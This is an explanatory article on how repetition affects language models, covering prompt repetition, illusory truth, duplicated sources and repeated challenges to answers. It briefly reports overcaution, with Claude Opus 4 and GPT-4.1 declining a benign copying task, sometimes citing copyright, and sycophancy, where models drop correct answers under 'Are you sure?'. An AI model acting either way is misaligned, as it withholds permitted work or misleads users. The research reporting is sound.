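GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so two copies of a token have different values, and the average of those values can change as the run grows. Most recent open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position but leaves the values alone. The rotation can make the attention weights on a run uneven, but the weights still sum to 1, so averaging equal values gives the same result. Gu and colleagues prove that in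 RoPE models, a run of identical tokens from the start of the input has identical vectors at every layer. In GPT2-XL, however, 62% of heads still had an attention sink on the first token when the whole input was one repeated token.

A different token at the front helps here too, because rotation lets its score vary with distance, which can carry some information about length, but it does not solve the problem. Barbero and colleagues simulated an untrained attention layer with several position schemes, and the representations converged at similar lengths in all of them. Their proof assumes a fading with distance that they concede does not always hold for RoPE, so the evidence for RoPE models is partly experimental.

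### Counting and copying in practice

Barbero and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model at the time, on strings of ones and zeros. They asked it for the last digit of a run of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" once the string was about 300 digits long. It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. One reason may be that an early token can influence the final vector through every later position, while the last token can do so only through its own. Hinting that the answer might not be a one helped considerably, and so did alternating the digits.

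Errors appeared sooner when the model had to add up or count ones. They grew quickly with length, and when there were around 100 or more ones, the model very often answered exactly 100. This looks more like estimating and settling on a familiar number than like counting.

The simplest fix is to break up the run of repeated tokens. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept Gemma's internal vectors well apart. Having an ordinary program do the counting also works, but only if the model can copy the run correctly into the program's input.

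### Chroma's repeated-words task

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) includes the largest of these tests on commercial models. Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable, but it published the code. Models had to reproduce exactly a text that repeated one word, such as "apple", with a single different word, such as "apples", somewhere in it. The test used seven word pairs and texts of 25 to 10,000 words, with 1,090 combinations of text length and position of the different word for each pair. The models ran at temperature 0, with extended reasoning off or at its minimum.

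Chroma mainly scored each copy by its edit distance from the original, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. It also recorded whether the different word appeared in the right place and how many words the model wrote.

Accuracy fell with length in every model. Three kinds of error stand out:

- **Misplaced words.** In the Claude and GPT families, the different word was most likely to be in the right place when it came early in the text. This is what we would expect from lost count, because each additional copy changes the weights most when there are few of them.
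- **Wrong length.** Claude models often kept writing the common word until they reached the output limit. GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many words for texts of 50 to 250 words, was most accurate around 500 and then wrote too few.
- **Drift.** Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the input, typically from 500 to 750 words. Qwen3-8B did so from about 5,000 words, and in one case wrote at length about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

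Claude Opus 4 declined the task in 2.89% of cases, sometimes citing copyright, and GPT-4.1 declined in 2.55%. Chroma left these refusals out of the published scores, so the scores describe only the texts that a model tried to copy. Chroma also dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo entirely because a content filter stopped 60% of its answers.

The task does not show which mechanism causes the failures, and Chroma does not claim that it does. The copy grows with the original, so a model may fail because it miscounts the words in the input, because its own output reinforces the common word, or because of the total length. The drift resembles what Yona and colleagues explain, but only the companies can inspect the neurons of closed models such as Gemini to check whether the cause is the same. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier and newer versions have since come out, so the lengths at which they failed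 are not a guide to current systems.

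## Giving the model the same prompt twice

Giving a model a second copy of the whole prompt often makes its answers more accurate, mainly when it answers without reasoning first, even though repetition caused loops, drift and miscounting in the experiments described so far. An early version of the method, RE2, puts the question into the input twice, an idea taken from the way people reread hard questions. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that RE2 gave consistent gains on reasoning tasks, except in some tests with ChatGPT. The usual explanation for these gains is the causal mask.

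### What the second copy adds

A multiple-choice question can list its options first, as in "(A) air, (B) table salt, (C) water, (D) ammonia. Which of these is a mixture and not a compound?" A model processes this question roughly as follows.

1. It computes the vectors for "air" from the text up to that point. They may carry all sorts of facts about air, such as that people breathe it, but nothing in the context makes its chemical make-up important.
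2. It does the same for the other three options.
3. The question's tokens can attend to the options, but the options' vectors no longer change. The final token has to pick an option using vectors that the model computed without the question.

If the prompt appears twice, the vectors of the first copy stay the same, because the mask stops its tokens from attending to the second copy. But in the second copy, "air" comes after the first copy's question, so its vectors can carry the fact that air is a mixture. At the final token, the model then only has to find the option with that property and give its letter. The k-th token of an L-token prompt can attend to k tokens in its first appearance and L + k in its second. In a 30-token prompt, these numbers are 3 and 33 for the third token.

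Models can also do some of the comparing at the final token, since it passes through many layers. That is why they often get options-first questions right even when the prompt appears only once.

### Testing the causal mask explanation

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested this explanation on 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions about a passage. When the passage came first, followed by the question and the options, average accuracy was 69.3%. When the passage came last, accuracy was 54.5%, about the same as with no passage.

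They considered two other explanations and found evidence against both. The first was that the models are less familiar with the second order. If so, instruction training, where the first order is more common, should widen the gap, but the gap was 14.7 points in models without such training and 14.1 points in models with it. The second was that the models forget the options by the end of the passage, but the models could still recite 94.7% of the options correctly.

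Models that can attend in both directions had much smaller gaps, with 2.3 points in Google's Flan-T5 and almost none in the 7-billion-parameter Dream. FalconMamba-7B, which processes text strictly from left to right but doesn't use softmax attention, had a gap of 18.5 points. The cause therefore seems to be one-way processing in general. BERT and similar two-way models had no gap, but they appear to have scored close to chance, so they are weak evidence.

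Repeating only the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points. In another test, Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, and accuracy fell by 26.8 points. Reordering the prompt lowered accuracy much less, so the blocking probably disrupted the models in other ways too.

### Seven commercial models

In February and March 2025, Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models from four companies: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. They published the results in December 2025. Each model took ten tests. Six came from three multiple-choice sets, each run in two versions, one with the question first and one with the options first. The other four were two sets of mathematics problems and two list tasks.

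That makes 70 combinations of model and test. If repetition had no effect, about seven of them would still pass the threshold of p < 0.1 by chance, and roughly half of those would be losses. The 47 gains and no losses reported earlier are far from that.

The multiple-choice gains were larger when the options came first, as we'd expect from the mask explanation. All seven models also gained a lot on two list tasks. In NameIndex, the model gets a list of 50 names and has to give the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.33% to 97.33%. In MiddleMatch, the model has to find the name between two given names in a list with many repeats. Leviathan and colleagues designed both tasks to demonstrate the method, so we shouldn't expect gains this large elsewhere. But the two tasks make up only 14 of the 70 combinations, so at least 33 of the wins were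 on standard tests.

The padding test described earlier rules out length alone as the cause. The models' outputs didn't get longer, which suggests that the second copy didn't set off copying loops.

A third copy often brought another large gain on the list tasks. The mask doesn't fully explain this, because every token in the second copy can already attend to the whole prompt. The third copy may help by giving the model another round of computation, starting from vectors that already contain information from the whole prompt.

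Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, found signs of both effects in models that process images as well as text. They compared two prompts with the same content and length, one in the order image, question, image, question and the other in the order image, image, question, question. An image can attend to the question only in the first prompt, which scored 0.31 to 1.15 points higher in all three models they tested. Inserting a plain white image between two copies of the question also raised reasoning scores, by 1.6 points in MiniCPM-o 4.5 but only 0.1 points in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A white image contains nothing relevant, so the gain must come from the extra positions, where the model can store intermediate results.

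### Why reasoning removes most of the gain

Leviathan and colleagues also ran 28 tests in which they encouraged the models to think step by step. Repeating the prompt gave significantly better results in 5 tests, significantly worse results in 1, and no significant difference in 22. Chance alone could produce about three significant results in 28 tests, so this is weak evidence that repetition still helps when models think step by step.

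The mask explanation accounts for this too. When a model reasons, it writes new tokens after the prompt, and these can attend to all of it. If the model starts by restating the question, it produces its own second copy. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often learn to do this in training. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much seven reasoning models copied from mathematics problems about 8,000 tokens long. Between 20.0% (Claude) and 43.7% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the three-item sequences in their reasoning also occurred in the prompt. The share was higher for longer problems, reaching 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus at 64,000 tokens. Not all of this copying is useful, and the paper proposes training models to copy less.

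Ok and Lee found that step-by-step reasoning cut the gap between their two prompt orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points. But the scoring method also changed, and accuracy was lower in both orders, so I give more weight to their result for Gemini 3 Flash, where the gap fell from 11.84 to 1.97 points.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gain from repeating the prompt was lost in Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only model. They compared instructions to answer directly with the tests' default prompts, which allow reasoning but don't require it.

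| Test | Points gained from a second copy, direct answers | Points gained from a second copy, default prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.51 | 0.08 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 4.40 | 1.40 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 1.72 | 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Average | 3.09 | 0.67 |

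Part of the drop is a ceiling effect. With default prompts and a single copy, the model already solved 95.6% of the GSM8K problems, so it had little room to improve. Without GSM8K, the average gain falls less steeply, from 1.98 to 0.81 points. But a ceiling effect can't explain the whole drop, because the gain also fell by more than half on OlympiadBench, where the model solved only 48% of the problems.

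The default prompts alone raised average accuracy from 50.35% to 77.75%, about nine times the gain from repetition. Letting the model reason is the better first step when that is an option.

Images are an exception. When Zhang and colleagues repeated both the image and the question for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the gain was 1.3 points with direct answers and 1.4 with default prompts. They attribute this to reasoning producing only text. A model can restate the question as it reasons, but it can't reproduce the image after the question so that the image's vectors incorporate information from the question.

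### Results that point the other way

In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) repeated only the question, giving it one, three or five times. They tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on 500 questions from each of three datasets and found no significant effect. The largest gain was 6 points, for Llama-3.1 8B on questions without a passage.

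Most of this fits the mask explanation. In the main version of the test, the passage already came before the question, so the question's tokens could attend to the whole passage even without a repeat. A sample of 500 questions could also be too small to detect a gain of a point or two.

Shaier and colleagues also report a result that is harder to explain. Placing the question both before and after the passage lets the passage attend to the question, but it did not improve accuracy. The benefit seems to depend on which part of the prompt can attend to which. In Ok and Lee's experiments, the options needed to attend to the passage. The passage may have much less need to attend to the question, because when the answer is a phrase in the text, the final tokens can attend to it directly. This suggests trying the passage before the question and options before repeating any text, since reordering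 adds no tokens.

Giving the model the prompt twice seems to help some models and not others, as Sapenov and Savelka (2026) conclude in *mmPISA-bench*. They used 25 questions from PISA, the international school assessment, in 43 languages, and ran each five times. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1's score rose from 78.9% to 84.2% when it got the prompt twice. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell slightly, from 87.5% to 86.6%.

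But the two models were prompted differently. Claude Haiku was told to write inside reasoning tags before giving its answer letter, because the shorter instructions used for GPT-5.1 had not worked on Haiku. Haiku wrote about 525 tokens per answer, and GPT-5.1 wrote 11. Haiku was therefore effectively reasoning, and its result is what we would expect from any model that reasons. Leviathan and colleagues did see gains in two earlier Claude models that answered directly.

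The clearest losses come from small models. In *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a second copy of the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, from 62.5% to 60.3%, although it raised the model's average on seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5%. MMLU has thousands of questions, so Qwen's drop of about 2 points is probably not noise. Gemma 4 E4B also lost accuracy on MMLU (74.0% to 72.9%), while Llama 3.2-3B gained a little (54.1% to 54.8%). Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the added length may be the cause of the losses, but they didn't test this separately. On a long-input test, repetition helped Qwen2.5-3B by 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 at 8,000, and made no difference at 16,000.

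### What a second copy costs

Repeating the prompt doubles the input. In the PISA test, GPT-5.1 used 6.09 million input tokens instead of 3.09 million, while its output stayed at 59,000 tokens. Letting it reason at low effort added about 523,000 output tokens and raised accuracy much further, to 93.7%. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, so the two methods probably cost similar amounts here.

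Repeating the prompt hardly changes the wait for an answer, because a model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time. Leviathan and colleagues measured longer waits only for the Claude models, on very long prompts.

Memory is a bigger problem, because the model stores the keys and values of every token in the context, and a second copy of the prompt doubles the memory they take up. It also quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens, which grows with the square of the length. For short prompts these comparisons are a small part of the work, and the total computation for the prompt only about doubled in tests by Widjaja and colleagues, where prompts averaged 236 tokens. The comparisons' share of the work grows with longer documents.

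Repeating only part of the prompt saves memory and computation. Widjaja and colleagues trained a small add-on that picks out the 15% of tokens that the model would find hardest to predict, then appended these under a line telling the model to pay attention to them. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 68.3% this way, almost as high as with a full second copy, while using 59.4% of the memory and 79.0% of the computation. In a separate comparison, repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less. Each model needs its own add-on, so users of closed models can't use this method.

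### Reminders in long sessions

Developers sometimes insert an instruction again every few turns of a long session to keep the model from ignoring it. The experiments above don't cover this practice, since they all used single prompts, and Leviathan and colleagues left conversations to future work. (Asking a question again after the model has answered is different again, because the context then contains the first answer.)

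The causal mask gives less reason to expect a benefit from reminders than from a doubled prompt. All later tokens in a session can already attend to an instruction at the start. A reminder adds a copy whose tokens can attend to the conversation before it, and it puts the instruction close to where the model writes its reply. How much that helps should depend on how far the attention weight on the original instruction has fallen as the session grew.

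The closest evidence comes from Gumaan, who instructed models not to repeat failed tool calls and found that the probability of those calls did not change. This is only a rough guide to the effect of repeating a prompt, because the instruction was new rather than repeated and the models were very small.

Repeated reminders also lengthen the context. Inserting a 300-token instruction after each of 40 turns adds 12,000 tokens, and attention from every later token is then spread over that many more tokens. A one-line reminder of the rule that matters would add far fewer tokens, and the results for partial repetition give some reason to try that first.

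## Repeated claims and repeated questions

Repeating a prompt in the context can make a model's answers more accurate, but repeating a claim might make the model treat it as truer. People rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, even without any evidence for it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, researchers ask models to rate statements and compare the ratings of familiar statements with those of new ones.

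### Illusory truth and mere exposure in people

Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 1977. As Bouleimen and colleagues describe it, students rated the truth of 60 statements across three sessions, two weeks apart. Statements repeated in every session got higher ratings than the others, whether they were true or false. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of later experiments by Dechêne and colleagues, which put the average effect at d = 0.50, or half a standard deviation. A 2021 study by Hassan and Barber, cited in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the second exposure brings the largest gain and each later one adds less. The usual explanation is fluency. A familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

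Familiarity can also raise ratings that have nothing to do with truth. In the mere exposure effect, which Zajonc described in 1968, people like something more because they have come across it before. If someone rates "Harrison and Harrison Ltd make pipe organs" as truer the second time, but also as more important, more interesting and more cheerful, that looks like mere exposure. To show a separate effect on truth, an experiment has to collect ratings on several scales and find that truth ratings rise more than the rest. Most studies of people measured only truth, so their results can't be used to separate the two effects.

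### A truth-specific effect in an older model

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and on 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements and then a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. The four rating scales ran from 1 to 6 and covered truth, interest, importance and sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful). The model has no memory from one prompt to the next, so the second prompt began by listing the earlier statements and the model's ratings of them.

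Griffin and colleagues fitted a line to the average ratings:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's rating when it is new, and r′ is its rating after an earlier exposure. The offset is how much the rating rises for a statement in the middle of the scale. A negative tilt means statements with high initial ratings gain less.

On the truth scale, the offset was 0.54 for the model and 0.26 for people, and the tilt was −0.18 for the model and −0.15 for people. Repetition would therefore raise the model's rating of a statement from 2 to about 2.8, or from 5 to about 5.3. On the other three scales, no offset differed significantly from zero for the model or for people, so the effect was specific to truth.

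The effect vanished in both people and the model when they rated a statement's truth in both rounds. The causes may differ, because the model's second prompt contained its earlier truth rating, and it could have copied the number.

### Five feeds of four posts

Bouleimen and colleagues reused the 100 statements from that study on four newer models. In each run, the model played a social media user and went through five feeds of four posts each, commenting on, resharing or ignoring posts. One post appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 appeared once each. In the same context, the model then rated the recurring post and three new claims from 1 to 7 on one of the four scales.

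The experiment covered every statement and scale, with ten different sets of filler posts and three identical repeats. Three of the models ran at two temperatures and GPT-5-nano at one, making seven combinations of model and temperature, 84,000 runs and 336,000 ratings in total. The table gives the average rating of recurring claims minus the average rating of new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest | Pattern |
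|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 | Truth rises most |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 | General rise |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.08 | −0.26 | No effect on truth |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 | Mixed |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect and Qwen only a mere exposure effect. The distinction matters for psychology, but Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, so for concerns about misinformation the two models can be treated as equally susceptible. Gemma doesn't quite reproduce the 2023 result, because its importance and sentiment ratings also rose by more than half a point. Its pattern looks more like a general rise in ratings, with a larger rise for truth.

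Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings most for the claims it had rated least true. At temperature 1, its truth offset was 0.868 and its tilt −0.365, measured from the scale's midpoint of 4. A claim rated 2 when new would rise to 3.6, while one rated 6 would rise only to 6.1. Leaving out the highest-rated statements barely changed the estimates, so a ceiling at the top of the scale doesn't explain this pattern.

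The surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, and the statement itself for about 24%. Repetition, scale and model together accounted for only 6.4%, and temperature made no noticeable difference. The average effects are clear because there are so many ratings, but knowing that a claim was repeated does little to help predict how a model will rate it in a particular feed.

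The design compares five exposures with none, so it can't show whether five have more effect than one. The model could also comment on or reshare the recurring post in every feed, and these reactions were added to its context. Some of the rise may come from the model staying consistent with them. All four models are also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

Earlier results that Bouleimen and colleagues cite also vary by model. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o withstood repeated false information, while Llama-2-13B quickly became less accurate. Geng and colleagues (2025) measured a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion, but the discussions included arguments as well as repetition.

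*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports that five models accepted more false claims after reading text that neither stated those claims nor gave evidence about them. Acceptance rose by about 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the claim. Researchers who compared ratings before and after a series of feeds could easily mistake this increase for an effect of repetition. Griffin and colleagues and Bouleimen and colleagues avoid the problem because their models rated new and familiar statements in the same context.

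### When several copies count as evidence

A model that answers from search results often finds the same claim in several documents. It can reasonably give the claim more credit if the documents are independent. Suppose a source reports a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and a reader starts with even odds that the claim is true.

- One report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the claim is 80% likely.
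- A second, independent report multiplies them by 4 again. The odds are now 16 to 1, or 94%.
- A copy of the first report would say the same thing whether or not the claim was true. It leaves the probability at 80%.
- If there is an even chance that the second report is a copy, it multiplies the odds by (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.5. The claim is then 86% likely.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models make this distinction. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The people and places were fictional, so the models couldn't answer from what they had learned in training. Each table named an invented source, and the researchers measured how far these source labels changed the probability of each answer. When each answer appeared in only one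 table, the models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media claim with extra support, which they presented in three ways.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 |
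| One table that names both users | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |

Two users agree in both of the first two cases, but the models' preferences moved more than five times as far when the table appeared twice. A second copy from the same user, which adds no evidence, moved them almost as far as a copy from a second user, and was enough to make all 13 models prefer the social media claim. Most of the apparent deference to a majority here is therefore a response to repeated text. Repetition may have this effect because attention can retrieve the same answer from more than one place, but Schuster and colleagues didn't test this by examining the models' internals.

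The first of two remedies was an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. It helped more when one user repeated a claim than when two different users made it, as it should, but in most cases it didn't restore the original preference for government sources.

The second remedy was further training, which they tested on Gemma-3-4B. A trainable version of the model learns to give the same answer probabilities when a table appears twice as the original model gives when it appears once. Training minimises

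L = 0.2 × D(original on one copy ‖ trained on one copy) + 0.8 × D(original on one copy ‖ trained on two copies)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the model's ordinary preferences in place, and the second removes the effect of the extra copy.

In tests that set a government source against a table without a source, training plus a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.55 points. It also reduced the ordinary preference for the government source from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The method also worked on source types absent from the training examples. But these results come from one small model answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning.

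If software can trace documents to their original source, grouping them by source seems better than deleting duplicates before the model reads them. Deletion would work for identical tables, but real copies often differ in wording, and a filter that ignores where documents come from would also delete independent confirmation.

Removing copies doesn't help when a single false document is enough to mislead a model. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) varied how many of ten search results were fabricated. Models accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time with one fabricated document and at least 98.0% of the time with five or more. The increase may not come from repetition alone, because each added fabrication also replaced another document.

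### Asking the same question again

Asking "Are you sure?" gives a model no new evidence about the question. The model may still change its answer, partly because training on human preferences can reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes when a model is challenged repeatedly. After each multiple-choice question, they sent the same follow-up nine times in a row, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong".

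They modelled the results as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Here the two states are a correct answer and an incorrect one. Let p be the probability that a correct answer becomes incorrect at the next turn, and q the probability that an incorrect answer becomes correct. If accuracy is now a, then at the next turn it is

a′ = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q

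Accuracy stops changing when the answers lost equal the answers gained. This happens at the stationary accuracy:

a∞ = q/(p + q)

For example, a model that starts at 80% accuracy might change a correct answer to an incorrect one with probability p = 0.10 at each challenge, and an incorrect answer to a correct one with probability q = 0.15. Out of 100 questions, the first challenge would turn 8 of its 80 correct answers incorrect and 3 of its 20 incorrect answers correct, so accuracy would fall to 75%. The next two challenges would lower it to about 71% and 68%. After nine, it would be 61.5%, close to the stationary accuracy of 0.15/0.25 = 60%. Accuracy falls even though an incorrect answer is more likely to change than a correct one, because the model starts with many more correct answers to lose.

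The stationary accuracy doesn't depend on the model's starting accuracy, so a model that starts below it should improve. He and colleagues saw this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points over the follow-ups. They suggest that random switching could explain the gain, since even guessing sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

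The tests on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, also included follow-ups that reworded the question. The table gives the difference between first-turn accuracy and estimated stationary accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and type of follow-up | "Think again" | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, plain | −9.4 | −15.6 | −11.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, reworded question | −2.8 | −1.9 | −7.2 |
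| GPT-4.1-nano, plain | −4.4 | −5.8 | −9.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reworded question | −0.3 | +1.3 | −1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, reworded question | −12.7 | −13.9 | −34.8 |

GPT-4o, which they tested with reworded questions from MMLU, lost 2.5, 3.3 and 6.3 points.

Rewording did much less damage than a plain challenge in the two models tested on both. But the test didn't isolate the effect of rewording, because each new version followed one of the same three challenges and could change the whole story, such as from flower pots to picture frames. The Claude results also aren't directly comparable with the rows above them, because Claude reasoned step by step, while the other two models answered with a single letter.

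The stationary figures are also extrapolations. For Gemini and "Are you sure?", the chain predicts an eventual fall from 41.4% to 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy He and colleagues observed was 36.4%. The chain gives every question the same chance of changing, although a model is probably much more likely to change some answers than others. The observed falls are safer to rely on, and were about 5 percentage points in both small models for "Are you sure?" and about 12 for "You are wrong". He and colleagues give no error bars.

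GPT-4.1-nano's estimated drops were far larger on opinion questions, from 26.6 points for "Think again" to 54.2 for "You are wrong". On these questions, the model's first answer counted as correct and any change counted as a loss, so the drops measure instability rather than error.

To test whether repetition alone lowered accuracy, He and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question nine more times without challenging it. Across 500 questions, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. The challenges therefore seem to cause most of the drop in accuracy, and repetition mainly gives them more chances to do so.

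### Newer models under a single challenge

A challenge to a model's answer can contain both social pressure and an argument. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to isolate the effect of the argument. When a model had answered an MMLU question correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, without saying that anyone disagreed, and asked again. With reasoning turned off, the models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%.

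Longer arguments were not consistently more persuasive. When the argument grew from one sentence to ten, the average rate at which seven models gave in to the argument rose only from 48.4% to 50.2%, though it rose by about 10 percentage points in two of the smaller Qwen models. Telling the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session, with the wording unchanged, raised the rate in all seven models, by an average of 7.1 points.

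Pressure without an argument can also change a model's answer. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and followed each answer with a single challenge, such as "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!". Some models abandoned correct answers, while others strongly resisted. Their accuracy before the challenge didn't fully explain the difference, so a model that scores well may still give up correct answers. Because the study challenged each answer only once, it can't show where accuracy would settle after nine challenges.

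Asking the question again in a new session is probably a better way to get a second opinion than asking "Are you sure?", because the model then answers without its first answer or any sign of doubt in the context. If the two answers differ, the user learns that the model's answer is uncertain. If they agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, since the same model can make the same mistake twice.

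## Many examples in one prompt

Many-shot prompting puts dozens to thousands of worked examples in the context before the question. These examples usually differ from one another, unlike repeated copies of a claim, which add nothing new after the first. A long prompt can now hold as much data as a small training set.

Five examples mostly show a model the layout of the task and the kind of answer it should give. They can't show the full range of answers when many answers are possible. In Clinic-150, for instance, a model sorts requests to a virtual assistant into 151 categories, such as "bill balance" and "improve credit score", and five examples cover at most five of them. If all categories are equally common, 100 random examples cover about 73, and 1,000 cover nearly all, with an average of six or seven examples per category.

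### Gains into the thousands of shots

In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested prompts of this size on five classification tasks and one summarisation task. They mainly used three versions of Llama-2-7B, with context windows of about 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. Classification examples averaged 21 to 27 tokens, so the longest prompts held 2,000 of them. The researchers averaged each result over ten random selections of examples and restricted the models' output to valid labels.

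Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token version by 36.8 points on average, and by as much as 50.8 points. The table compares its best accuracy with the original version's, which had room for only 100 to 162 examples. The two versions performed about equally on short prompts, so most of the difference should come from the extra examples.

| Task | Labels | Best accuracy, 4,000-token window | Best accuracy, 80,000-token window | Examples needed for 95% of the latter |
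|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 75 |
| TREC-fine (same, in more detail) | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 500 |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 500 |
| Banking-77 (bank customers' queries) | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 1,000 |

Tasks with more labels gained more from long prompts, as the arithmetic for Clinic-150 would suggest. But the number of labels isn't the only factor. When Bertsch and colleagues removed half the labels, the models needed fewer examples for the two largest tasks but more for some of the smaller ones.

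The choice of examples also matters less when the prompt contains many of them. A common technique is to search a collection for the examples most similar to each new question. On Banking-77, this technique beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Developers can therefore use the same random set for every question, which saves computation because the software can process the set once and store the resulting keys and values.

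Fine-tuning, which trains the model's parameters on the examples, is the main alternative to putting them in the prompt. With small sets of examples, prompting generally gave better results than a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting only a few added parameters. On most tasks, full fine-tuning on far more examples than fit in the context window gave the best results. It also reduces the compute needed for each later answer, since the model no longer has to attend to thousands of examples.

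Larger models gained less from very long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy leveled off early. The models could write invalid labels in this test, so part of the gain came from learning which labels existed.

In *Many-shot in-context learning*, published the same year, Agarwal and colleagues found improvements on classification and text generation with Google's Gemini 1.5. According to *AdapShot* (2026), they saw substantial gains from hundreds of examples and tried two variants, "Reinforced ICL" and "Unsupervised ICL", that need less human-labelled data.

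In more recent tests, gains often end well before the context window is full. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models up to 512 examples of arithmetic with altered rules, which they had to work out from the examples alone. GPT-5 improved steadily and leveled off at around 32 examples. Llama3 8B reached 32.7% accuracy, then dropped sharply after 128 examples, and two very small Qwen models showed no clear improvement. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), which covers languages with little training data, gains leveled off after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples. Translation quality fell as the prompts approached the limit of the window, possibly because attention was spread over too many tokens.

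The type of task probably explains much of this variation. *AdapShot* cites work by Zou and colleagues (2025) that separates tasks where a model can rely on examples similar to the question from tasks where it has to learn from all the examples. Models handled 64,000 tokens on the first type, but some did worse with 16,000 tokens on the second. Sorting bank queries seems to belong to the first type and inferring an arithmetic rule to the second.

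The length of each example also limits how many fit in the context window. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) studies examples that include written-out reasoning. One such geometry example can be about 30 times as long as one from Banking-77, so a window that holds thousands of ordinary examples typically holds at most a few hundred examples with reasoning.

### Order and grouping

When a prompt has few examples, changing their order can change a model's answers. Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the examples and measured the share of predictions that changed. On every task, the share with 1,000 examples was less than half the share with 10.

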